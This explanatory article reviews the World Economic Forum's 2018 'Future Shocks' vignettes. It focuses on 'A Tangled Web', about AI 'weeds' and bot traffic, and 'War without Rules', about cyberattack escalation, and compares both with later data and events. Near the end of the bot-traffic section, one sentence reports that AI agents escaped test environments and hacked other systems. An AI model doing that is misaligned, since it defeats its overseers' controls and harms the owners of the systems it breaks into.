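# The World Economic Forum's 2018 "Future Shocks": ten what-if vignettes, from AI "weeds" to war without rules

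## Why the World Economic Forum added "Future Shocks" to its 2018 risk report

"Future Shocks" is a section of the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018*. It contains ten texts of about 200 words each, describing sudden breakdowns in things that many countries depend on, such as the food supply, world trade, the internet or the banks. The Forum is an international organisation in Geneva that brings together governments, companies and civil society groups, and is best known for its annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. It has published a Global Risks Report shortly before that meeting every year since 2006.

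### The survey and what its averages hide

The report is based mainly on an opinion poll, the Global Risks Perception Survey. The Forum ran it from 28 August to 1 November 2017 among its own network of business, government, academic and civil society figures, members of the Institute of Risk Management (a professional body) and contacts of the report's advisory board. The Forum counts around 1,000 participants, but the ratings come from the 871 who assessed at least one of the 30 listed risks. Among participants who gave their details, nearly half worked in business, 43% lived in Europe and 70% were men.

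The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as an uncertain event or condition that could significantly harm several countries or industries within the next ten years. Each respondent scored each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. On the likelihood scale, 1 ("very unlikely") meant a probability below 20% over the ten years, each further step covered roughly another 20 points, and 5 ("very likely") meant more than 81%. The impact scale ran from "minimal" to "catastrophic". The Forum then took a simple average of each set of scores and plotted the 30 risks on a chart by likelihood and impact. Extreme weather ranked first for likelihood. Weapons of mass destruction ranked first for impact but were not among the ten most likely risks.

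This method handles rare events badly. Everything below 20% gets the same score, so a respondent cannot tell the Forum whether an event has one chance in six or one in ten thousand. For example, the 2018 report's chapter on the environment includes an estimate that the maize harvests of China and the United States, the two largest growers, have a one-in-twenty chance per decade of failing together. The Forum expected such a failure to cause widespread famine, but it would score 1 on the survey's scale. Averaging the scores also hides disagreement, since a risk averages 3 whether everyone scores it 3 or half the respondents score it 1 and the other half 5.

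The larger gap is that respondents rate each risk by itself. The Forum tried to address this with a second question, which asked 719 people to pick the three to six pairs of risks they thought were most closely connected. The most popular pair was unemployment and the harmful effects of new technology. Nobody chose 56 of the 435 possible pairs, which is 13%, though the report prints 20%. To map the results, the Forum divided each pair's count by the count for the most popular pair and took the square root, so a pair chosen a quarter as often got a line half as strong. The map shows which risks people connect, but not the order of events, a third failure that follows from the first two, or a loop in which the last failure makes the first one worse.

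### The Forum's own reasons

The report's executive summary calls Future Shocks "a warning against complacency", mostly about the economy. Growth was picking up, with the International Monetary Fund expecting 3.6% for 2017 after 3.2% the year before, and survey respondents had moved economic risks well down their lists. The World Economic Forum asked whether this optimism was becoming a blind spot. Respondents were not optimistic about other risks. They expected risks to rise in 2018 in 59% of their answers and to fall in only 7%, and 93% of them expected worse friction between major powers.

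The other reason concerns how complex systems fail. The Forum argued that people have become good at managing risks they can isolate, but remain much worse at managing those in systems with feedback loops (where an effect strengthens its own cause) and tipping points (where a small extra push produces a large change). As trouble spreads through such a system, the damage may be out of proportion to the initial shock. The system could suffer a "runaway collapse" or slide into a new, worse state that is hard to leave. The Forum illustrated the second danger with the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Governments averted a runaway collapse of the financial system, but the crisis still set off political and social disruptions that few people understood ten years later. The Forum compared systems under repeated stress to elastic that loses its ability to snap back.

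Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, and Børge Brende, its president, said in their preface that they wanted readers to prepare "not just for familiar slow-burn risks, but for dramatic disruptions" that cause fast and irreversible harm. Ten-year averages suit slow-burn risks, but a short story is better suited to sudden disruptions because its writer has to set out the order in which one failure leads to another.

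Two other series began in the same edition. Hindsight revisited risks from earlier reports to see how they had developed. The first three were antimicrobial resistance, youth unemployment and "digital wildfires", the Forum's 2013 name for something close to fake news. Risk Reassessment featured outside specialists. Roland Kupers, an adviser on complexity, wrote about resilience in organisations, and the author Michele Wucker wrote about the mental biases that lead managers to neglect dangers.

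### How the ten texts came about

The report's lead author was Aengus Collins. According to the acknowledgements, the series "leans heavily" on a workshop that the Forum held in Geneva on 6 October 2017. The 33 named participants included people from Nestlé, UNICEF, the German defence ministry, the Vatican, the World Meteorological Organization and the vaccine alliance Gavi. The survey was still open that day, so the workshop could not have drawn on its final results.

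The World Economic Forum also credits particular people whose suggestions "strongly shaped" seven of the ten shocks:

- "A Tangled Web": Joelle Jenny
- "The Death of Trade": the Forum's own expert council on trade and investment
- "Democracy Buckles": Daniel Drezner and Paul Scharre
- "Precision Extinction": Jahda Swanborough, a member of the Forum's staff
- "Inequality Ingested": Kamal Sinclair, Christopher Zember and Mike Evans
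- "War without Rules": the political scientist Ian Bremmer
- "Walled Off": Tim Noonan of the International Trade Union Confederation, who had also attended the workshop

The acknowledgements do not record who wrote which sentences, or which ideas the group considered and rejected. A small group of experts chose the ten shocks and published no selection criteria.

The full set, in the order of *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018), is as follows.

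| Vignette | The breakdown | AI in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Grim Reaping | Harvests fail in several major growing regions at once | |
| A Tangled Web | Low-level algorithms, or "AI weeds", choke the internet | **Yes** |
| The Death of Trade | Trade wars spread and the bodies that settle disputes cannot stop them | |
| Democracy Buckles | Populism threatens the social order in a mature democracy | |
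| Precision Extinction | AI-piloted drone ships wipe out much of the world's fish | **Yes** |
| Into the Abyss | A chain of financial crises overwhelms governments | |
| Inequality Ingested | Enhancement drugs and bioengineering widen the gap between rich and poor | |
| War without Rules | Cyberattacks between states escalate unpredictably | |
| Identity Geopolitics | Disputes over self-determination start a regional conflict | |
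| Walled Off | The internet splits into national or regional pieces | |

### What a vignette contains and what it leaves out

All ten vignettes have much the same format, with a title, a one-line summary and about three short paragraphs. They describe a trigger, the spread from the first failure to others, a consequence for societies or states, and finally a remedy, although the Forum did not label these four parts.

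In "The Death of Trade", the trigger is a trade dispute, possibly a minor one, at a time of rising protectionism. The dispute spreads because each country's retaliation hurts firms further along the supply chain, and those firms' governments then retaliate too. The same pressures weaken the institutions that should settle the dispute. The consequences are lower output, fewer jobs and, in the extreme case, "gunboat diplomacy on trade". The remedy is to win back public support for open trade by cushioning the people and regions that lose from it.

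None of the ten texts in *The Global Risks Report 2018* gives a probability, names a country or gives a date by which the shock might happen. Their only statistic is that a third of the fish people eat is caught illegally, although the rest of the report has figures on nearly every page. Most of the steps in the scenarios are worded with "could", "might" or "would". The introduction states: "These are not predictions. They are food for thought and action". It then asks readers which shocks could upset their own world and what they could do to prevent them.

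Nobody can score the vignettes as forecasts. The usual measure for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a global trade breakdown by the end of 2027 will score 0.01 if it does not happen and 0.81 if it does. "The Death of Trade" gives no probability. It also has no deadline, so the outcome can never be a definite 0, because a defender can always say the shock is still coming. It is also unclear how bad trade would have to get for the outcome to count as a 1. The survey is closer to a real forecast because it has probability bands and a ten-year window, which closes in the autumn of 2027.

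Each vignette can still be compared with events, one part at a time. The first check is whether something like the trigger occurred and, if so, whether the trouble spread by the route described, by another route, or not at all. The next is whether the consequences followed and whether anyone tried the remedy. If the trigger occurred but the trouble didn't spread, that suggests the system had more slack than the Forum's experts assumed.

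Loose wording makes matching events easy to find, so an event should count as a match only if it shares a vignette's mechanism as well as its subject. Some of the ten also started from developments already under way, according to the introduction. By December 2017, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body that only four of its seven seats were filled, and the World Economic Forum discussed this in the same report. A vignette about weak trade institutions therefore deserves little credit for predicting that part of its story.

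### The 2019 set and what came after

The Forum had used scenarios before 2018. The 2007 edition presented one about a pandemic, including the role false information would play. The 2018 edition introduced a fixed format with its own section. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) has ten more Future Shocks under an almost identical introduction. Collins was again the lead author, a Geneva workshop on 4 October 2018 again supplied ideas, and the executive summary now called each text a "what-if" scenario. The subjects included international quarrels over rain-making ("Weather Wars"), cities running out of water ("Tapped Out") and populist attacks on central banks ("Monetary Populism").

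AI appears in two of the ten vignettes, as it had the year before. In "Digital Panopticon", cameras and sensors record people's faces, walk and voices, and algorithms analyse the results. This biometric surveillance makes authoritarian rule easier because everyone is visible and traceable. "Emotional Disruption" is about software that reads or predicts feelings. The World Economic Forum saw possible benefits in psychological care, but also a risk that extremists would use the software to identify emotionally receptive people and find the triggers that might push them towards violence. It proposed ethical limits on research and a right for individuals to opt out. A third vignette, "Open Secrets", is sometimes relevant to the same readers, but it is about code-breaking by quantum computers and doesn't involve AI.

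Both of these AI shocks concern what governments, companies or extremists might do to people with the technology. In 2018, "A Tangled Web" had raised a different worry, that software could do damage just by growing, without anyone intending it. The second set did not include that idea.

The series then faded from the report. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) has six chapters, each on a major risk, and its preface doesn't mention Future Shocks, which the prefaces of the previous two years had announced. *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) closes with something similar under another name, a two-page postscript called "Foresight on Frontier Risks", in which a council of outside experts listed nine little-known shocks. A few resemble those of 2018, including an accidental war that grows out of a skirmish because governments lack accurate information, and an established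 democracy that turns authoritarian by legal means. AI has a minor role in one, as a tool for spreading disinformation during an uprising. Each entry is only one or two sentences long, giving a trigger and a consequence but no longer suggesting remedies.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) lists neither Future Shocks nor the postscript in its contents. The Forum had meanwhile redesigned its survey and added a part on the knock-on effects of each risk, which brought some of the interest in cascades into the questionnaire. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has no Future Shocks section either, and explores risks in long thematic chapters instead of vignettes. One of its six themes is "AI at large". For the report's survey, more than 1,300 experts judged the severity of 33 risks over one, two and ten years. They ranked harmful outcomes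 of AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

The World Economic Forum now publishes scenarios outside its risk report. When it announced the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it pointed to two separate papers that each set out four possible futures. One paper covers the world economy to 2030, and the other covers jobs under different assumptions about AI and skills. The scenarios come with indicators to watch, which the 2018 vignettes did not have.

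## "A Tangled Web": AI weeds that choke the internet

"A Tangled Web" is the only one of the ten vignettes in which AI itself is the problem, rather than a tool for something else such as illegal fishing. It asks whether harm might come from "AI weeds", meaning "low-level algorithms that slowly choke off the internet", rather than from the more familiar fear of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) taking control from humans. Weeds can do damage without intelligence or a plan, by multiplying and using up what other plants need.

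### The argument, step by step

The trigger is growth in the number of algorithms, which the Forum said were already multiplying in 2018. It wrote that explosive growth would become more likely as people came to rely on "code that writes code", and that the amount of code could then outrun "our capacity to track and control it". The Forum does not explain how harmless little programs would come to run in huge numbers without an owner noticing the bill. A program that writes programs produces files, and a file uses no bandwidth until somebody runs it on a computer that somebody pays for. Computer worms get round this by breaking into other people's machines, but the Forum mentions malicious use only later, as an extra danger.

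Neglect would let the weeds spread. The Forum described this as a tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains from using it and bears little of the harm, and gave plastic in the ocean as an example. The internet would gradually become less efficient. Businesses would deliver services more slowly, the Internet of Things (machines and household objects with a network connection) would work badly, and users would get frustrated. Some governments might wall off parts of the internet, which is the subject of another vignette. Malicious actors might also spread the weeds on purpose or turn them into weapons.

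As a remedy, the Forum expected ordinary users to worry more about "digital hygiene", roughly the upkeep of their own devices and accounts. It emphasized "robust and enforceable" regulation of AI more, without which people might "in effect be crowded out from the internet".

The vignette is an odd fit for a section on sudden breakdowns. The weeds work "slowly", the World Economic Forum calls such problems "chronic", and the main consequence is a "trend". Only the phrase "explosive growth" suggests a shock. The Forum was more dramatic in *Future shocks* (2018), the article that promoted the section. It kept the word "slowly" but put the vignette under the heading "Algorithms shut down the internet" and told readers that the report predicted massive disruption, which the vignette does not.

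Joëlle Jenny, who is credited with shaping the text, came from diplomacy. The World Economic Forum's profile *Joëlle Jenny* lists her as a former director for security policy and conflict prevention at the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. She led its external policies on cyber, maritime and space security, arms control and counter-terrorism, and later became an associate at Harvard and at the University of Exeter. Her companion article for the World Economic Forum, *AI weeds*, is subtitled "what they are, how they could choke off the internet" and opens with rising nationalism and shifts in geopolitical power. Her background may explain why the vignette is more informative about neglect and regulation than about how the weeds would spread.

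### The commons argument in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 operators share a network and each can deploy a bot, a program that carries out tasks online automatically. Each bot brings its operator 1 unit of benefit but slows the network, which does 5 units of harm spread evenly across all 1,000 operators. An operator who deploys a bot gains 1 unit and bears only 0.005 units of the harm it does, so is 0.995 units better off for deploying it, whatever the others do. All 1,000 therefore deploy one. Each then gains 1 unit but bears 5 units of harm (1,000 × 0.005), and ends up 4 units worse off than if nobody had deployed a bot.

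In general, with *n* operators, a gain *g* per bot for its operator and a cost *c* per bot shared equally among all operators, everyone deploys if *g* > *c*/*n*, and everyone ends up worse off if *c* > *g*. With these numbers, both conditions hold for any cost between 1 and 1,000. An operator large enough to bear more than 20% of the cost would not deploy, because its loss would exceed its gain of 1. A fee of more than 1 per bot would also deter any operator.

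This calculation doesn't depend on AI, which matters only because it makes bots cheaper to build and gives them more to do. The calculation also assumes that the burden spreads evenly, but in practice much of it falls on whoever runs the site that the bot visits. A website's owner can also restrict access to it, which nobody can do for the ocean.

### Weeds as traffic

The Forum never specified what the weeds are. Its summary line refers to "the performance of the internet", which best fits automated traffic. The weeds could also be machine-made text and video, or software that nobody keeps track of.

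On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic online. Cloudflare's network sits between millions of websites and their visitors. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026) gives the split as 57.4% bots and 42.6% people. The same article puts crawlers that gather AI training data at 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers at 10.7%. Together these exceed the bots' 57.4%, so they must be shares of crawler traffic, not of all requests.

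The headline number covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a web page's text and structure. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out that this leaves out streaming, apps, games and email. Counting only HTML also raises the bots' share, because a person's browser fetches the HTML and then perhaps dozens of images and scripts, while many bots fetch only the HTML. An angry blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, observed that Cloudflare's own dashboard still showed about two-thirds of traffic as human when set to count everything.

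It is not clear that this crossover was the first. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) had already reported that non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests that year, more than people did. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), search crawlers and monitoring tools first overtook humans more than a decade ago. The *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) from Imperva, a security firm owned by the French group Thales, puts bots at just over 53% of web traffic in 2025, a small rise from 51% the year before.

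In *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Rudy Yang says the counts disagree because no company can see the whole web and no standard method exists. Agents that imitate human browsing evade the detectors. Detectors also mistake real visitors for bots, and Osmonbekov cites work at the University of Bamberg with soft-block rates of 7% to 15% from such mistakes. Most of the firms that count bots also sell protection from them, so high counts help their business, though the counts may still be right. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published in September, announced that more than half of the traffic reaching the company's customers' sites was automated and offered tools to identify, block or charge those visitors.

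AI accounts for a smaller but fast-growing part of this traffic. Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, put AI bots at 4.2% of HTML requests, plus 4.5% for Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and AI training. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, used data from the company 51Degrees to report that visits from AI bots had risen by more than 60% in a year. The two firms monitor different sites, so the difference between 4.2% and 13% does not measure growth. HUMAN Security, another vendor, analysed over a quadrillion online interactions in 2025. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises its finding that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled, while all automated traffic grew by 23%. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851%, but it started from such a small base that it remained a tiny share of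 the total.

The damage is easiest to see at sites without much money. Tech Policy Press' *Creepy AI Crawlers Are Turning the Internet into a Haunted House* argues that AI crawlers make websites slower and more expensive for people to reach. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. Bots made about 35% of its page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that only its central servers hold. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fending off AI crawlers took 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week. These cases fit the commons argument, except that the burden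 falls on a few hosts instead of on everyone.

There is also some evidence of neglect. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% let all ten in. That could be the festering problem the Forum had in mind. It could also be a sensible choice by site owners, either because bots cost them almost nothing or because they want AI shopping agents to find them.

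### Weeds as text and video

Axios' *AI could choke on its own exhaust as it fills the web* (2023) reported expert estimates that AI might produce as much as 90% of the information online within a few years. The search-marketing firm Graphite (2025) measured a lower share in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, after running 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive through an AI-text detector. By its count, AI wrote about half of the new articles from late 2024 on, and the share had stopped rising.

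The estimate depends on the detector's accuracy. Graphite's detector flagged as AI-written 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT, which people had presumably written, and missed 0.6% of articles the firm had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At those error rates, a measured share of 50% means a true share of (0.50 − 0.042) / (0.994 − 0.042), or about 48%. But the error rates may not hold for text that people have edited or newer models have generated. The archive also lacks many news sites with paywalls, which raises AI's share of the sample.

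Some of this material does crowd out better things. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI* describes nonsensical AI-made videos for toddlers with tens of millions of views, and a channel that earned $1.2 million from such "educational" content. But these videos use up attention, and a bad video takes no more bandwidth than a good one. The vignette is about an internet that works badly rather than one full of rubbish.

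### Weeds as code

"Code that writes code" is the part of the vignette that has most clearly come true, and two studies from 2026 measured its effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is only partly reassuring, because the same share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals, and reversals only capture the mistakes that somebody noticed.

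Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a 180% increase, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

So people are writing code faster than they can keep up with it. But those who review, test and release software seem to hold the surplus back. The vignette's scenario depends on that surplus being released and run, and neither study found anything like that.

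### Has the internet got worse?

If weeds were choking the internet, it should be slower, less reliable or less used than in 2018. Speeds have risen. The testing company Ookla put the world's average fixed-line download speed at about 40 megabits per second at the end of 2017. By 2025 its median, which a few very fast lines cannot inflate, was roughly 100. Belson counted 174 major outages in 2025 and attributed almost half of them to government-ordered shutdowns.

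People are not using the internet less either. Belson found that internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025, compared with 17% in 2024. His baseline excludes bot traffic, although TechRadar's headline attributed much of the growth to bots. HUMAN Security put the growth in human traffic at about 3%. Humans account for a shrinking share of a growing total, which doesn't mean they are being crowded out. Some bots are also acting on people's behalf. Sandi Besen, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), noted that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches.

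These Ookla averages measure the user's connection, but crawlers strain the servers at the other end. If a host buys more capacity to keep its pages fast, the harm takes the form of higher costs, which speed tests don't measure.

The other difficulty for the vignette is that most of today's bots have owners. Among "verified" bots, whose identity Cloudflare can check, Belson attributes over 28% of traffic to Googlebot, about 7.5% to OpenAI's training crawler and 6% to Microsoft's Bingbot. MediaPost's *Chatbot Traffic Rises 60% YoY* (2026) puts Amazon's crawler at more than 4% of all web visits. A list of verified bots omits operators who hide, and Thales puts malicious bots at 40% of all internet traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). But a bot that steals passwords also has an operator. Overgrazing would have been a better comparison than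 weeds, since sheep have owners who could take them off the field.

### Malicious use

The nearest thing to a web-wide AI-driven scare came in October 2026, though it did not involve AI weeds. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass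 attacks remain elusive*).

Users lost service for a while, as in the vignette, but because site owners were cautious, not because anything had multiplied. An older use of the weed metaphor fits the episode better. Carrigan (2015), in *what if we talked of digital 'weeds' rather than 'viruses'?*, quotes a passage from Finn Brunton's book *Spam* about the antivirus researcher Alan Solomon, who preferred the word "weeds" to "viruses" for harmful code. Brunton liked the term because it directs attention to the garden. His example was a monoculture of badly maintained Windows computers, and a web that depends on PHP for 70% of its sites has the same weakness.

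Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These cases are closer to the loss of control the Forum described.

### The rules the vignette asked for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. These powers are strong by the standards of 2018, but they apply to the companies that make models and to what the models can do. The Act doesn't limit how many automated requests anyone may send to a website. Its closest provision requires providers to have a policy for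 respecting copyright opt-outs when they collect training data.

The rules that govern bot traffic in practice are mostly private. A site can list unwelcome bots in a file called robots.txt, and Belson found that AI crawlers were the bots sites most often barred completely. Bots can ignore the file, but Cloudflare's newer tools block them or charge them for access. Charging is one of the things that ends the trap in the invented example. These tools only work for sites that use such a service, and they let a company with a commercial interest control access.

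### What became of the name

The phrase "AI weeds" did not catch on. It survives on the Forum's own pages and in reprints such as *A Tangled Web* (2018), published by Oliver Wyman, a consultancy whose parent company helped produce the report. "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made content, became the popular term, which Fast Company South Africa dates to around 2023. *Generated content is an invasive species in the online ecosystem* (Werdmuller, 2024) endorses a comparison very close to the Forum's. Betteridge's *The information grey goo* takes its image from Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario of tiny self-copying machines that consume everything on Earth. All three terms describe what people see on their screens, and the crawler traffic that costs Wikimedia money still has no popular name.

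## "War without Rules": cyberattacks that escalate by mistake

"War without Rules", a vignette that Ian Bremmer helped to shape, is about cyberattacks between states that "escalate unpredictably owing to a lack of agreed protocols", according to its summary line. The text never mentions AI, so interpreting it as a warning about AI-driven conflict means reading later developments into it.

### From a blackout to a war

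The World Economic Forum claimed that states' ability to launch cyberattacks was growing faster than their ability to deal with them. This left "a fog of uncertainty" in which one miscalculation could start a spiral of retaliation. The scenario starts when a cyberattack on a country's critical infrastructure interrupts essential services and kills people, and pressure to hit back builds quickly.

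Attribution, working out who carried out the attack, takes longer. If the attack develops faster than the investigation, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country and draw it into the conflict. A cyberweapon may also spread through shared networks into countries that nobody meant to attack. In the confusion, somebody may resort to conventional military force.

The Forum did not explain why a government would strike before it knew who had attacked it. In a nuclear crisis, a leader who waits may lose the missiles needed to respond. After a blackout, a country can usually still retaliate a month later, so the pressure to act quickly is mostly political. The exception is an intrusion that seems to threaten the country's weapons or the systems that control them. The vignette leaves out this case, but much of the later research is about it.

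The Forum wanted governments to speed up work on ground rules for cyberwarfare like those of conventional warfare, which make behaviour more predictable and slow crises down. It suggested adapting the principles of transparency, proportionality (keeping a response in scale with the attack) and non-proliferation to cyberspace. It said states could perhaps ban whole classes of cyberweapons, as they had banned biological and chemical weapons.

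### The precedents

Elsewhere in the 2018 report, the World Economic Forum described several attacks that show where these ideas came from. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid shut down 30 substations and left 230,000 people without power. In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, hit 300,000 machines in 150 countries and disrupted hospitals, railways and banks. Someone limited the damage by finding a "kill switch" in the program. Later that year, NotPetya cost Merck, FedEx and Maersk around $300 million each in a single quarter.

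NotPetya had already spread across borders in the way the vignette describes. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies around the world, including in countries outside the conflict. It caused enormous damage, but no war had followed when the Forum published its report. A month later, in February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the United States responded with sanctions.

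### The panel at Davos

On 26 January 2018 the World Economic Forum held an hour-long session called "Future Shocks: Cyberwar without Rules", developed with *TIME*. Edward Felsenthal, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated it. The speakers were Ash Carter, US defence secretary from 2015 to 2017; Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; and Jean Yang, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

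According to CyberScoop's *‘Next generation’ of Silicon Valley leaders more willing to work with feds*, Carter blamed part of the problem on the technology industry having grown up "in an ungoverned way". He argued that a couple of decades of "Wild West" had left vulnerabilities and immature defences. He thought relations between the industry and government were improving after the damage done by Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance.

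The Russian state outlet RT published a hostile account, *‘US hacks and meddling quite unlike China & Russia’s hacks and meddling’* (2018). In RT's telling, Carter distinguished espionage, which he disliked but did not complain about, from harmful covert action. He repeated about half a dozen times that an "attack is an attack". He also wanted the United States to have a settled doctrine and a "war plan" for responding to harmful acts that it cannot clearly attribute. That is in tension with the vignette, in which responding without clear attribution causes the conflict to escalate.

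Felsenthal gave a small example of this uncertainty when he wondered aloud whether a hack had caused the false missile alert that Hawaii had sent out two weeks earlier. Carter replied that the causes were human error and a badly designed interface.

Neither account quotes Smith or Yang on the rules, but Smith had publicly called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians (Vanian, 2017, *Here's Why Microsoft President Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*). In a lecture at the UN in Geneva, he said governments should promise not to attack targets including hospitals, electrical grids and other countries' political processes (Geneva Graduate Institute, *Brad Smith*).

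### The links since 2018

The trigger has not occurred in full. Nobody has publicly shown that a state's cyberattack on infrastructure killed people on a large scale. The clearest recorded death from a cyberattack followed a criminal gang's 2024 attack on a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death.

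The worry about attribution was well founded. On 9 February 2018, two weeks after the panel, malware disrupted the website, Wi-Fi and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony, where athletes from both Koreas marched together. Its code contained clues that pointed to North Korean hackers. The security firm Kaspersky showed that the attackers had forged one of the most convincing clues, a piece of hidden data that records which tools built a program. Within weeks, American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence, and US prosecutors charged some of its officers in October 2020. A South Korean reprisal against the North would have hit the wrong country. The false clues caused some confusion, but South Korea did not retaliate.

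The Viasat attack also spread beyond its target. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring, although they kept generating electricity. Germany belongs to NATO, so the disruption there was close to the accidental widening of conflict that the Forum feared. The EU, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in May, but nobody treated the disruption to the turbines as a reason to join the fighting.

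States have sometimes responded to hacking with military or diplomatic action. In May 2019 Israel announced that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building where it said the hackers worked. This is the nearest case to the last step of the vignette, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes that weekend, and Israel had no doubt about whom it was hitting. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September 2022 over a July attack on government systems, which it had investigated for nearly eight weeks with American help. Further attacks on Albanian systems followed within days, a kind of escalation without armed force.

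In the wars since 2022, cyberattacks have mostly accompanied fighting that had other causes. Smith returned to Davos in 2022 and said Russia's war had begun in cyberspace on 23 February. GZERO Media's *Brad Smith* describes how Microsoft helped Ukraine move government data from physical servers into the cloud, where missiles could not destroy it. In December 2023, hackers cut off Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile network with about 24 million customers. In January 2024, a cyberattack left more than 600 apartment blocks in Lviv without heating for almost two days. During Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, a group widely linked to Israel disrupted an Iranian bank and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency.

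The pattern continued in 2026. After US forces seized Venezuela's president in January, Donald Trump hinted that American "expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas. In March, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a pro-Iranian group claimed a cyberattack that disrupted Stryker, a US medical-device maker. In each case the armed conflict, or the decision to use force, came before the cyberattack or alongside it, rather than after it as in the Forum's vignette.

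### Why states have held back

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing websites, another 25 were American counter-operations against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking, and ten fell into neither group. States that responded tended to match the severity of the original attack or stay below it.

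The count omits operations that stayed secret, and most of the 272 were spying or brief disruption. Only 14.76%, or about 40, tried to damage or destroy something. Even if none of those 40 led to armed force, the record could not rule out an alarming risk of, say, one in twenty per destructive attack. If each attack carried the same independent risk *p* of leading to armed force, the chance that none would do so is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 7%. The record also contains nothing like the mass-casualty attack in the vignette.

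In Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an experiment in which they gave almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, accounts of an attack on US infrastructure. They varied the damage and whether the attack was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear strike. When the scenario included thousands of American deaths, 42% supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55% after an airstrike and 62% after a nuclear strike.

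So the means of attack matters even when the death toll is the same. Kreps and Schneider suggested that people may find cyberattacks less frightening, or may doubt that anyone can identify the culprit. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study, makes the cause less clear, because it cites evidence that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, and a president who wanted to act would not need a majority.

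Another survey experiment, with 800 people, also found caution. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose more aggressive options. In the accompanying wargames, players representing China tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer an "escalatory offramp", a way to respond without using the army. For example, after Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish banks and government websites.

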